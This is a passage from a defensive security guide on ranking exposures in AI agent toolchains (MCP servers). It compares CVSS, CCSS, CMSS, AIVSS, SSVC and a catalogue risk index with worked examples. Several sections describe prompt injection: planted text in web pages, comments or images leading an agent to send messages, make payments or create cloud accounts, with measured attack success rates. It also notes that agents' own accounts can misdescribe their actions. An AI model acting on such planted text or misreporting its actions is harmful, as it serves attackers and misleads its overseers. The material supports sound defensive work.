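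NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score if the organisation that issued the CVE has supplied one. With the two changes, most new CVEs probably get no score from NIST, although the announcement gives no percentage. Many will still have a score from the issuing organisation, but teams lose a second opinion on them, which was useful because scorers can disagree.

The change matters for agent toolchains because many MCP servers are small open-source projects. NIST's criteria favour flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact, and NIST acknowledges that a low-priority CVE may still significantly affect the systems that have it. A flaw in a little-used server could be the most serious exposure at a company that gave the server its production keys. If the team's software treats a missing score as zero, it will put this flaw at the bottom of the list. The team should mark the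 flaw as unscored and assess it by hand, or ask NIST to analyse it, which anyone can do by email.

### Where CVSS still helps

CVSS was designed to describe known flaws in software that many organisations use, and it works best for that. CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote, for example, is in the same code on every machine with an affected version, so everyone can use the same careful assessment. If a fix is available and easy to install, a high score is reason enough to install it without first drawing a reach graph.

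For flaws that need more thought, the vector string is more useful than the score because its parts provide several of the facts needed to build a reach graph.

| Part of the vector | What it tells the team | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Who can reach this copy of the server |
| Privileges required | Whether the attacker needs an account | Whether a password or key is exposed somewhere |
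| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | Whether an agent would do it without asking |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | What the attacker could do there | Which data and keys the server holds |
| Impact on subsequent systems | Whether the harm can spread | Which systems those keys open |
| Exploit maturity | Whether attackers have used the flaw or exploit code exists | How likely they are to target this organisation |

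Flaws with the same CVSS score can differ in ways that matter to the ranking. In version 3.1, the 9.8 flaw would drop to 8.8 if the attacker needed an ordinary account, and also if a victim had to click something. On a server where only two trusted engineers have accounts, the first variant may be almost useless to an outsider, while the second could work against either engineer.

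## Scores made for configuration, misuse and agents

Most exposures in an agent toolchain have no published CVSS score, so several groups have built scores that fit them better. NIST adapted CVSS to configuration settings in 2010 and to misused features in 2012. Newer methods add facts about agents or score MCP servers from their code. Each covers something CVSS leaves out, but most still can't distinguish a server that holds fake data from one that can read a company's signing key.

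### CCSS: scoring a setting

Scarfone and Mell based the Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS) on version 2 of CVSS. They kept its 0-to-10 scale and base equation but changed many of the facts an analyst must supply.

| Group | CVSS version 2 | CCSS |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Where the attacker must be, how hard the attack is, how many logins it needs, and the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | The same six metrics, plus whether the weakness is active or passive and what level of privilege an attacker gains |
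| Temporal | Exploit code, available patches, and confidence that the flaw exists | How often attackers try the weakness, and how well defences other than changing the setting work |
| Environmental | Collateral damage, the share of systems affected, and how much each kind of loss matters | All of these, plus how attractive the targets are, which defences are in place, and what privileges users have locally |

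The temporal metrics had to change because an attacker needs no exploit code to use a server that requires no login, and the server's maker has nothing to patch.

The active/passive metric covers settings that do harm without an attack. A passive weakness stops something that should happen, such as the recording of logins. In one of NIST's examples, a Solaris machine with its kernel audit log switched off gets a base score of 5.0. An agent whose tool calls leave no record has the same kind of weakness.

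#### The equations

The base score takes three steps:

1. Impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
2. Exploitability = 20 × access vector × authentication × access complexity
3. Base score = (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176

C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.275 for a partial loss or 0.660 for a complete one. If all three are 0, so is the score. The other values are:

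| Metric | Hardest for the attacker | Middle | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access vector | Local: 0.395 | Adjacent network: 0.646 | Network: 1.0 |
| Authentication | Two or more logins: 0.45 | One login: 0.56 | None: 0.704 |
| Access complexity | High: 0.35 | Medium: 0.61 | Low: 0.71 |

The temporal score multiplies exploitability by two factors, one for the frequency of attacks (0.6 to 1.2) and one for the available defences (0.4 to 1.0). The environmental score replaces the second factor with one for the defences in place. It also adjusts for local conditions and recalculates the impact.

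#### NIST's automatic logon example

If Windows XP logs a user on automatically, anyone who can get to the computer can start it and use that person's account. Scarfone and Mell score this setting in all three ways.

- **Base, 4.6:** An ordinary user's account gives a partial loss of each kind, so the impact is 6.4. The attacker must be at the machine but needs no login or special skill, so exploitability is 3.9.
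- **Temporal, 3.7:** Attacks are rare, and other measures, such as locking the room, partly prevent them. Exploitability falls to 1.9.
- **Environmental, 6.1:** At an invented company, few machines have the setting, attackers would prefer other targets, and physical security is limited. Exploitability falls again, to 1.6. But most users there have administrator rights, so an intruder would gain complete control, and the impact rises to its maximum of 10.

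The final score is higher than the base score even though an attack has become less likely. The increase comes from the users' privileges, which are separate from the logon setting. A team could use the same adjustment for an MCP server that runs as root.

#### What CCSS leaves out

Scarfone and Mell tell analysts to count only the direct impact on the target system in the base score. If a wrong permission lets users put a malicious file in a shared folder, the base score covers the machine that hosts the folder but not the machines of people who open the file. They found indirect impact hard to calculate because it depends on the settings of other, unknown systems. For an MCP server that holds keys, the indirect impact is often most of the harm.

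The collateral damage metric can restore some of it, because the metric multiplies the impact by up to 2. Each company has to decide what counts as "slight" or "catastrophic" damage.

Analysts must also score each issue separately. A readable password and a database open to the whole network would get two scores, and neither would show that the two issues together give an attacker the data. Scarfone and Mell acknowledge that such dependencies matter and that they had no standard way to record them.

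One environmental metric in CCSS lowers the score when few machines have the setting. That makes sense for planning a company-wide change, but it can mislead a team by lowering the score of a setting found only on the machine that holds the production keys.

Scoring by hand can also lead to mistakes, even in NIST's own examples. In one example, about a Solaris file that lists who may schedule commands, the explanation describes only a partial loss of integrity, which would score 2.1. But the published vector also includes losses of confidentiality and availability, which raise the score to 4.6.

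### CMSS: scoring a feature that works as designed

The sister system covers feature misuse, which involves no faulty code or bad setting. *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* (LeMay, Scarfone and Mell, 2012) gives the example of a person who assumes that an instant message under a friend's name came from that friend. An attacker who has taken over the friend's messaging program can send a link to a malicious website, and the person is likely to trust it.

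An attacker can misuse an agent's email tool in a similar way. The tool sends whatever message the agent gives it, and its designers assumed the agent would follow its user's wishes. If an attacker's instructions in a customer's comment make the agent send an email, the tool has still worked correctly.

CMSS uses the same base equation as CCSS, but its access complexity metric also reflects how likely a user is to do what the attacker needs. LeMay and colleagues rate complexity low if an email program displays malicious messages automatically, since the user will open the program sooner or later. They rate it medium if the user has to take one ordinary step, such as clicking a link, and high if the user has to take several unusual ones.

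This guidance helps with prompt injection, which analysts can score in several ways under CVSS. The table applies it to the support assistant that reads orders and sends emails to customers, assuming that customers can comment without logging in and that an attack causes partial losses of confidentiality and integrity.

| What has to happen | Access complexity | CMSS base score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads every new comment automatically | Low | 6.4 |
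| An engineer asks the agent about the order | Medium | 5.8 |
| An engineer approves a series of strange-looking actions | High | 4.0 |

The last row depends on the engineer noticing that the actions are strange. Anthropic found that users approve 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that medium would often be the better choice. CMSS also has no metric for how easily text can mislead the model, because it was designed in 2012 with misleading people in mind.

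The first two scores differ by 0.6, which is only just meaningful, because LeMay and colleagues don't intend a gap of less than 0.5 to be significant.

#### How far NIST's two systems spread

Neither system was ready for everyday use when NIST published it. Scarfone and Mell described CCSS data as "not yet directly useful to organizations for decision making". Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database had tried CCSS on many settings, but the plan depended on software vendors scoring their own products.

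Two years later, LeMay and colleagues described CMSS data in the same words. CCSS could draw on an existing catalogue of settings, the Common Configuration Enumeration, but nobody had compiled a list of misuse vulnerabilities for CMSS to score. Neither report gives an example of an organisation that used these scores to choose its repairs.

Both systems appeared more than a decade before MCP, so a team that wants scores for its MCP servers has to work them out itself. It can calculate the base scores with a CVSS version 2 calculator, since the equation is the same.

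### AIVSS: adding the agent to a CVSS score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 was current in mid-2026, according to *AI Security* (2026), an article from the security company Spektion.

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. If a reporting tool has a flaw that exposes its database, an attacker still has to find and extract the data. An autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

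An analyst gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent | Scores 1 if the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Needs a person's approval for every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Has read-only tools or none | Has broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Takes only structured input | Plans and uses tools directly from written prompts |
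| Context | Takes nothing from its surroundings | Bases decisions on many signals around it |
| Non-determinism | Always does the same thing with the same input | Varies widely and has weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Leaves a full record of its decisions | Gives no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | Has one fixed identity | Can take on other roles as it runs |
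| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works within a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The formula has two parts, in which *F* is the sum of the ten factors:

1. Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*
2. AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 with weak defences or none, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones. *T* defaults to 0.97 and *M* to 1.00.

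In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant over a long conversation, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5.

1. Uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
2. AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The uplift has raised a low-severity flaw to high severity. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises the team to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory or requiring more approvals. This is sound advice for prompt injection, which developers can't fully patch.

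#### Do the weights rest on evidence?

These scores so far rest mainly on judgement. OWASP calls the lowest value of *M* a "provisional anchor" that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. It sets *T* at 0.97 for published exploits, almost as high as for active attacks, because prompt injections are written in ordinary language and are easy to reuse. The argument is reasonable, but OWASP offers no measurements to support the figure.

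The ten factors have the same weight, so remembering past conversations counts as much as acting alone in production. An appendix reports a survey of contributors about which risks are worst, but this is also opinion rather than data on attacks.

A small judgement can change the severity rating. In the example above, OWASP gives self-modification a full point because the assistant updates its own goals. But its rubric reserves a full point for agents that can change their tools, control flow or code, and gives half a point to those that can change only their prompts or settings. Half a point would lower the score to 6.7 and the severity to medium.

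The formula also produces some strange results. A flaw that scores 0 under CVSS, meaning it does no harm to any system, would score 6.3 in the same assistant. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three as critical, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and the other three as high. Since OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for first place.

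AIVSS is of little use for ranking the flaws within a single agent. If *F*, *T* and *M* stay the same, a higher CVSS score always gives a higher AIVSS score, so both scores rank the flaws in the same order. The examples avoid this by rescoring the factors for each scenario, which leaves more room for disagreement.

None of the ten factors records which data and keys an attacker could get. OWASP instead tells analysts to account for everything the agent can reach when they rate the impact on other systems in the CVSS score. This is good advice, but those ratings are still coarse. If a setting has no CVE, analysts must also work out their own CVSS score before they can apply the formula.

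### SSVC: a decision instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision, such as scheduling a repair or making it immediately, rather than a score. An analyst answers a few questions by choosing from short lists, then looks up the combination of answers in a table. The AIVSS project is working on an SSVC method for agents, which OWASP intends people to use alongside AIVSS scores.

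One part of that method exists as a draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, from the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It asks three questions about an agent:

| Question | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can it do on its own? | Constrained | Capable | High leverage |
| How much do its surroundings change its behaviour? | Isolated | Connected | Pervasive |
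| How well can people predict and check its behaviour? | Verifiable | Uncertain | Opaque |

The 27 combinations fall into three levels. A "copilot" acts under close human oversight and can't run code, a "specialist" has considerable autonomy within one area, and a "prime mover" can direct other systems and change its own logic. The support assistant would probably be capable, connected and uncertain, which would make it a specialist.

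One advantage of the table is that anyone can check a row and dispute it. For example, one row classifies an agent with constrained power, pervasive surroundings and opaque behaviour as a prime mover, which is hard to defend because such an agent by definition has little ability to act. A team can see that row and change it, but might not notice a similar problem in a formula's weights.

The levels are too coarse to rank many agents, since 16 of the 27 combinations give "specialist". They also can't rank the exposures of a single agent, because CERT/CC recommends assessing the level for the whole system, for instance after a major update, rather than for each vulnerability. Every exposure that leads to the support assistant would have the same level, so the team would need SSVC's other questions to rank them.

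An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, combines AIVSS and SSVC. Users mark each factor as present, absent or unsure, and the tool sorts risks into priority levels. It accepts scores from any version of CVSS, but OWASP warns against putting version 3.1 scores into the AIVSS formula, so the tool's results may not agree with those from OWASP's formula.

### A risk index from public catalogues

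The methods so far need an analyst to judge each case. *MCP-in-SoS* tries to automate this work for MCP servers. The study scanned 222 Python repositories from GitHub, each with more than 100 stars, and matched the results to two public catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of software weakness, and its companion, CAPEC, lists types of attack.

The scans produced 15,962 findings of 51 types, and 191 repositories (86.0%) had at least one. The researchers used two code-analysis programs and, for some repositories, a scanner made for MCP. A language model drafted 54 of the search rules. The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so the 86% is better evidence of how many servers need a closer look than of how many an attacker could exploit. Hasan and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers, and the difference shows how much such figures depend on the tools.

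#### The formula

The risk index for a type of weakness is

*R* = (*LA* × *LE* × *MI*) × (*TS* × *CC*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| *LA* | How likely this type of attack is to succeed | CAPEC |
| *LE* | How likely an attacker is to exploit the weakness | CWE |
| *MI* | The number of stages of development at which the weakness can arise | CWE |
| *TS* | The typical severity of the attack | CAPEC |
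| *CC* | The number of consequences listed for the weakness | CWE |

For one weakness, which lets users get around authorisation by changing an identifier, the calculation is (3 × 3 × 1) × (5 × 3) = 135. The first bracket represents likelihood and the second impact. The researchers then report the index on a scale up to 100.

| Type of weakness | Risk index |
|---|---|
| Incorrect permissions on a critical resource | 100.0 |
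| SQL injection, where input changes a database command | 83.3 |
| Incorrect authorisation | 75.0 |
| Missing authorisation | 33.3 |
| Missing authentication | 25.0 |
| Confused deputy | 5.0 |

Some weaknesses at the bottom of this table score too low. A confused deputy, the weakness behind prompt injection, scores one-twentieth as much as a wrong permission, even though prompt injection can let an attacker use every tool an agent has. Missing authorisation scores less than half as much as incorrect authorisation, so a server with a faulty check ranks as worse than a server with no check.

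The researchers acknowledge that the effect of a confused deputy depends on which tools and resources the server can reach and on whether access controls are in place, and the catalogues contain neither fact.

Another weakness of the formula is *MI*, which counts the stages at which developers could have introduced the fault. Once a scan has found a fault in the code, this number has no bearing on whether an attacker will use it. If the example above had three such stages instead of one, its index would triple, although the server would be no more dangerous.

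The catalogues also have large gaps. In the version the researchers used, 76.4% of weaknesses had no value for likelihood of exploit, and 43.9% of attacks had none for likelihood of success. When one value was missing, the researchers copied the other, so the formula multiplies a single estimate by itself and exaggerates the differences between weaknesses.

#### Scores for whole repositories

To score a repository, the researchers average its findings' indexes, giving extra weight to high values, and multiply the result by log₁₀(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of findings. A repository with one missing-authentication finding would get 25 × 0.30 = 7.5, and one with 99 such findings would get 25 × 2 = 50. The second may have more code to fix, but one missing authentication check can be enough to let an attacker in.

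The researchers then rescale the results so that the lowest-scoring repository gets 0 and the highest gets 100. They place 47.6% of the 191 repositories in the "high" band and 18.3% in "very high". These bands reflect a repository's position between the sample's lowest and highest scores, so adding one much worse repository could move others down a band.

#### Which weaknesses occur together

The most useful idea in *MCP-in-SoS* for a ranking is to look at combinations of weaknesses. The paper sorts weaknesses into four groups: protocol (mainly logins and access control), tools, resources (data and files) and prompts (the handling of crafted input). Protocol weaknesses were present in 87% of the repositories with tool weaknesses, 88% of those with resource weaknesses and 94% of those with prompt weaknesses. Of the repositories with prompt weaknesses, 94% also had resource weaknesses and 78%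 had tool weaknesses.

The researchers interpret these overlaps as chains, in which weak access control lets an attacker reach a dangerous tool. However, protocol weaknesses were common overall, which makes the 87% less striking. Missing authorisation alone occurred in 154 of the 191 repositories, or 81%. Large projects may also have more weaknesses of every kind.

Two weaknesses in one repository don't necessarily connect, and the paper reports no tests of complete chains. Zha and colleagues, by contrast, ran the chains they found and confirmed 19 of 20. A team that finds an overlap should check whether one weakness leads to the other before adding an edge to the reach graph.

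### One open server under every method

The two build-log servers from the argument for ranking by reach make a good test. Both are now on the company network with their logins switched off, and anyone there can use a tool that returns any file the server's account can read. The demo server holds made-up logs, while the release server can also read the key that signs the company's software. The same assistant uses both servers, with read-only access and approval required for each call, and it keeps no memory between sessions.

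| Method | Release server | Demo server |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| CCSS base score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| CCSS environmental score | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| CMSS base score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AIVSS | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Agentic impact level | Copilot | Copilot |
| *MCP-in-SoS*, missing authentication | 25.0 out of 100 | 25.0 out of 100 |
| Loss by reach, in invented points | 100 | 1 |

Ratings of the release server range from critical under AIVSS to the lowest possible agentic impact level. CCSS gives it the same base score as the Solaris machine with its audit log disabled, because each involves one partial loss and needs no login.

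The assistant's AIVSS factors add up to 2.5, with one point for language and half a point each for non-determinism, opacity and persistence. They raise the CVSS score by 0.3, into the critical band. But an attacker on the company network can bypass the assistant and call the server directly, so these factors raise the score without playing any part in the attack. The agentic impact level has the opposite problem, because the assistant counts as a copilot for being constrained, isolated and uncertain, and those limits don't apply to an attacker who bypasses it.

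The catalogue index depends on how the team classifies the problem. The release server scores 25.0 if the team classifies it as missing authentication, but 100 if they classify it as the account's permission to read the signing key. A code scan would find no difference between the servers, because that permission exists only on one machine.

Only the CCSS environmental score differs between the two servers. The analyst gave the release server a high need for confidentiality and catastrophic collateral damage, and the demo server a low need for confidentiality and no collateral damage. CMSS has similar environmental metrics, so its score would probably differ too. But to choose those ratings, someone first had to discover that the release server can read the signing key and work out what an attacker could do with it. A team that has done this already knows which server to fix first. The score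 is still useful if the company's reports require a number from 0 to 10.

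## Ranking a set of exposures, step by step

Two servers are easy to compare once a team knows what each can reach, but a longer list is harder to rank because it mixes servers, keys and vulnerable programs that have little in common. The six exposures below belong to an invented company whose team can fix only two or three this week.

| | Exposure | Recorded facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Demo server | Open to the internet over HTTP, with no login and a tool that runs any command. The machine holds made-up data and no keys, can't open outgoing connections and resets every night. |
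| B | Cloud assistant | A stdio server on an engineer's laptop holds a live cloud administrator key. Its agent reads public web pages and makes cloud calls without approval. |
| C | Document server | Open to the internet behind an OAuth login. It can read only documents that the company has already published. |
| D | Old key | An administrator key sits in a public repository. The service rejects it. |
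| E | HR server | It gives any employee's HR record to anyone on the office network, with no login. |
| F | Vulnerable client | A malicious server could make this program run commands on a second engineer's laptop, a flaw with a CVE rated 9.6. It connects only to one server, which the company runs. The laptop holds source code. |

### The procedure

1. **Record the facts.** For each exposure, write down the transport, login, keys, account, tools, approvals and sources of outside text. Mark each fact as tested, read from a file or assumed.
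2. **Find who can start.** List the plausible starting positions, such as a stranger on the internet, a visitor to the office or the author of a web page.
3. **Trace what is reachable.** From each position, follow every edge in the reach graph, including those that pass through keys and agents. Drop a path if it lacks a condition it needs, since signals don't simply add up.
4. **Place the exposure in a tier.** Use the worst outcome that any plausible attacker could reach.
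5. **Adjust for ease of attack.** Within a tier, put first whatever more people can attack with less preparation. Swap two exposures in different tiers only if the lower one is more likely to be attacked by a factor clearly larger than the ratio of their impacts.
6. **Note confidence.** Write "high" if someone has tested the deciding facts, "medium" if one rests on a file or the owner's word, and "low" if one is an assumption. Leave the tier as it is, and name the check that would settle the doubt.

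| Tier | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Control of many systems, or the power to create new access |
| 2 | Serious harm confined to one system, data set or group of people |
| 3 | Little of value, such as a short outage or documents already public |
| 4 | Nothing an attacker can use now |

Each company has to set its own boundaries between tiers. A hospital might put any exposure of patient records in tier 1.

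### The order it gives

| Rank | Exposure | Tier | Who can start | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, cloud assistant | 1 | Anyone whose text the agent reads | Medium: nobody has tested how the agent treats planted text |
| 2 | E, HR server | 2 | Anyone on the office network | High: a tester without a login fetched a dummy record |
| 3 | F, vulnerable client | 2 | Someone who controls the company's server | Low: the team assumes that the client uses no other server |
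| 4 | A, demo server | 3 | Anyone on the internet | Medium: the isolation appears in a settings file but is untested |
| 5 | C, document server | 3 | Someone with a login, or a way past it | Medium: the owner says that every document is public |
| 6 | D, old key | 4 | Nobody | High: the service rejected the key |

B comes first even though nobody can connect to it from outside. An attacker who gets text onto a page the agent reads could have the agent create a cloud account for them. They could then log in directly, so they wouldn't need the agent to send any data out.

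E and F are in the same tier, but a visitor with a laptop can read the HR records in E, while an attacker has to take over another server before exploiting F.

The order of F and A is the least certain. A stranger will probably run commands on A, the demo server, within weeks. Suppose an attack on F would do 100 times as much harm as one on A. Then A should come first if the chance of an attack on F in the same period is below about one in 100. The team has no good way to estimate that chance, so it leaves F ahead and records the doubt. Updating F's client and adding a login to A are both quick, so the team loses little if it has the order wrong.

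### Compared with a CVSS order

A scanner that looks up CVEs would report only F. The team could calculate its own version 3.1 base scores for the other exposures, treating the engineer's request to read a web page as user interaction.

| Exposure | Rank by the procedure | Published score | Base score, including the team's own | Rank by base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | None | 9.6 | Joint 2 |
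| E | 2 | None | 7.5 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 9.6 | 9.6 | Joint 2 |
| A | 4 | None | 9.8 | 1 |
| C | 5 | None | None | Unranked |
| D | 6 | None | None | Unranked |

A falls from first to fourth, and E rises from fourth to second, mainly because base scores ignore what a machine holds.

B and F have the same base metrics: network attack vector, low complexity, no privileges required, user interaction required, changed scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. But anyone who publishes a web page can start an attack on B and reach the whole cloud account, while an attacker targeting F must control one particular server and reaches only one laptop.

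C and D have no weakness to score. The two methods agree that they can wait.

Environmental metrics would remove much of the disagreement. A would fall to 8.0, like the earlier demo machine. Rating E's confidentiality high and limiting the attack to the office network would raise E to 8.3. B and F would then be tied at the top, followed by E and A. The team could separate B from F by recording that F is harder to attack in this company.

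### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below starts again from the original facts and changes one thing.

| Changed fact | New order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | B E F A C D | |
| A can open outgoing connections | B A E F C D | Strangers could use the machine to attack other companies, so A joins tier 2 |
| B's agent needs approval for each cloud call | B E F A C D | An attack is less likely, but one careless approval could still open the account |
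| B's key can only read a usage report | E F A B C D | B drops to tier 3 |
| C can also read unpublished contracts | B E C F A D | C joins tier 2, and stealing a login is easier than taking over F's server |
| D's key still works | D B E F A C | Anyone can copy the key and use it directly |
| E shows logged-in employees only their own records | B F A E C D | A stolen login now gives one person's record |
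| F can connect to any server its user chooses | B F E A C D | An attacker on the internet only has to persuade the engineer to add a server |

Changes to what an attacker could reach moved an exposure by two to five places. The approval requirement did not change the ranking, and F's wider choice of servers moved F by only one place. This pattern is partly a result of the procedure, which gives reach more weight than ease, but it still helps a team decide which facts to check first. For example, one harmless call to the service would show whether D belongs at the top or bottom of the list.

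An attacker could realistically persuade an engineer to add a malicious server. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and started malware on Windows before the agent called any tool.

### One repair that closes several paths

Suppose the team now finds a copy of B's cloud key on the second engineer's laptop. An attacker who exploits F could use the key to control the cloud account, so F joins B in tier 1. The comparison of possible repairs below uses invented values of 1,000 for the cloud account, 200 for the HR records, 100 for the laptop and 1 for the demo machine. C and D add nothing.

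| Repair | A | B | E | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,100 | 2,301 |
| Revoke the shared key and issue two keys with only minor rights | 1 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 301 |
| Update F's client | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,201 |
| Keep web pages away from B's agent | 1 | 0 | 200 | 1,100 | 1,301 |
| Put a login on the HR server | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,100 | 2,101 |

Replacing the key comes first because both routes to the cloud account depend on it. A team that handled each exposure separately might instead update the client and restrict the agent. Those two repairs would close the same routes but leave the administrator key on both laptops for the next attacker who got in.

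The sum gives F's path the same weight as B's, although an attack on F is much less likely. If the team ignored F, replacing the key and keeping web pages away from the agent would each remove 1,000 points. Replacing the key would still be the better choice, because it also protects the account from malware on the laptop.

### Validating the ranking

So far the ranking depends on files, owners' statements and a few tests. The team can check most of the remaining facts without harming anything.

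| Exposure | Safe test | Result that would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | From the demo machine, try to contact the company network and an outside test address | Either connection succeeds |
| B | In a copy with a decoy key, put a harmless instruction on a page the team controls | The agent turns out to have no route to the key |
| C | Log in as an ordinary user and list the documents | An unpublished document appears |
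| D | Make one call that only asks the service who owns the key | The service accepts the key |
| E | Request a dummy record from networks outside the office | The server answers |
| F | Read the client's version and settings, and log its outgoing connections | The client is already fixed, or contacts a second server |

None of these tests needs a working exploit or real customer data. The owner of each system should agree to the test beforehand and know how to stop it.

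An attack-path check tests each edge and then the complete path. For B, the team would check that the agent reads outside pages, that it can call the cloud server without approval, and that the key can create accounts. If any of these is false, the path to a new cloud account is broken. If all are true but the agent ignores the planted text, the team has learnt only that one wording failed once. An attack that works 32% of the time still has nearly a one-in-three chance of failing three times in a row.

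#### What MCP Pitfall Lab found

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) compared reading a server's code with running attacks against it. They built three workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, each with a vulnerable server and a hardened one. The vulnerable servers accepted any destination for a message or payment, and lacked proper checks and logs. The hardened servers checked destinations against a list and logged sensitive actions.

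A code checker found 29 problems in the three carelessly written servers and none in the hardened ones. The repairs averaged 27 lines of code. Attacks on the running systems gave less clear-cut results.

| Workflow | Attack success, careless server | Attack success, hardened server |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.3% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

In the cryptocurrency workflow, half of the attacks still worked against a server that had passed the code check. The attack success rate rose in the document workflow, but with 36 runs listed per workflow, the increase is at most six attacks and could be due to chance. Hao and Tan don't identify a cause beyond noting that hardening can change how an agent behaves.

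Static tools can also disagree with one another. A checker that read an inventory of each server's tools and controls still reported 16 findings on the hardened servers, compared with 27 on the careless ones. In a separate accuracy test, it caught all 12 problems but raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases where there was no problem.

Two kinds of problem appeared only when the system ran. Private data passed from one tool into another, and text in an image steered a later action. In one test, the attacker's chosen destination appeared only inside an image. The agent sent its message to that destination in all five runs with the careless server and in none of the five with the hardened one. The hardened system still read the image and sent a message, so the repair had not simply switched the feature off.

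Overall, 31.9% of 2,579 attacks succeeded, but the four OpenAI models tested are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about a current agent. The need to run tests depends less on the model, because a team can't tell from one tool's code what an agent will pass to another. Hao and Tan judged success from records of tool calls, since an agent's own account can leave out or misdescribe what it did. A team that tests B should likewise look for the decoy key in the cloud log rather than ask the agent what happened.

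Padilla gives another reason to test the running server. It may be a different version from the published code, or it may have a wrapper program or operator-added settings that the code doesn't show.

#### Rescanning and confidence

After a repair, the team should repeat the test that revealed the exposure, from the same starting position. It should also recalculate the ranking after any change to a server, package, key or source of outside text. Internet-facing servers appear and disappear quickly, so the team should scan them regularly.

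With confidence in a separate column from impact, the team can sort by impact to choose repairs, then pick its next tests from the doubtful items near the top. Multiplying the two into a single score could delay an important test. For example, an untested key with a one-in-ten chance of opening the cloud account would score 100, below the HR server's 200. It might wait for weeks, although a one-minute test would show whether its impact is 1,000 or zero.

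### Whether such rankings predict attacks

The procedure estimates where an attack would do the most damage, not where attackers will strike first. If someone breaks into the demo server and finds nothing, that doesn't make the ranking wrong. It would be wrong if attackers regularly caused more harm through low-ranked exposures than through high-ranked ones.

#### What EPSS and the known-exploited list offer

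For flaws with a CVE, a team can get outside evidence about attackers. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) describes two sources. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used.

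Both could help with F. If its CVE is in the KEV catalogue, attackers are using the flaw somewhere, and the team has more reason to update the client today. But neither source shows that this copy connects to a single trusted server.

Muth and Margraf combine such evidence with local facts for water utilities and similar sites:

Urgency = (severity × criticality × exposure) + threat bonus

Severity is the CVSS score, with a minimum of 5.0. Criticality ranges from 1.0 for office systems to 1.5 for equipment that controls a physical process. Exposure is 1.0 for internal systems and 1.5 for those visible on the internet. Before any threat bonus, a flaw rated 5.0 on an internet-facing pump controller scores 5.0 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 11.25, which ranks it above a flaw rated 9.6 on an internal office machine. The weights are cautious because missing a serious flaw at a site that controls physical processes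 is worse than a false alarm.

The formula, EPSS and KEV all start from a CVE, so they can't rank A, B or E, which don't have one. That is a large gap if Microsoft is right that more than half of successful attacks on cloud workloads result from misconfigurations.

Because of this gap, one product can also be listed while another with the same weakness is not. LiteLLM, the gateway to several model providers, has a feature that tests an MCP server by running its start command. Attackers sent it their own commands, and CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in June 2026. Wiz warns that any tool that tests servers this way has the same basic problem if an attacker can reach the feature. A company with a similar in-house tool would find no entry for it in either source.

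Timing is another limit. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* found the same delay in November 2026 for a flaw in Vite, a web development tool. According to Wiz, people who attack open-source AI software often start before a flaw has a CVE, by studying the fix as soon as it appears in the code.

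#### Attacks on decoy servers

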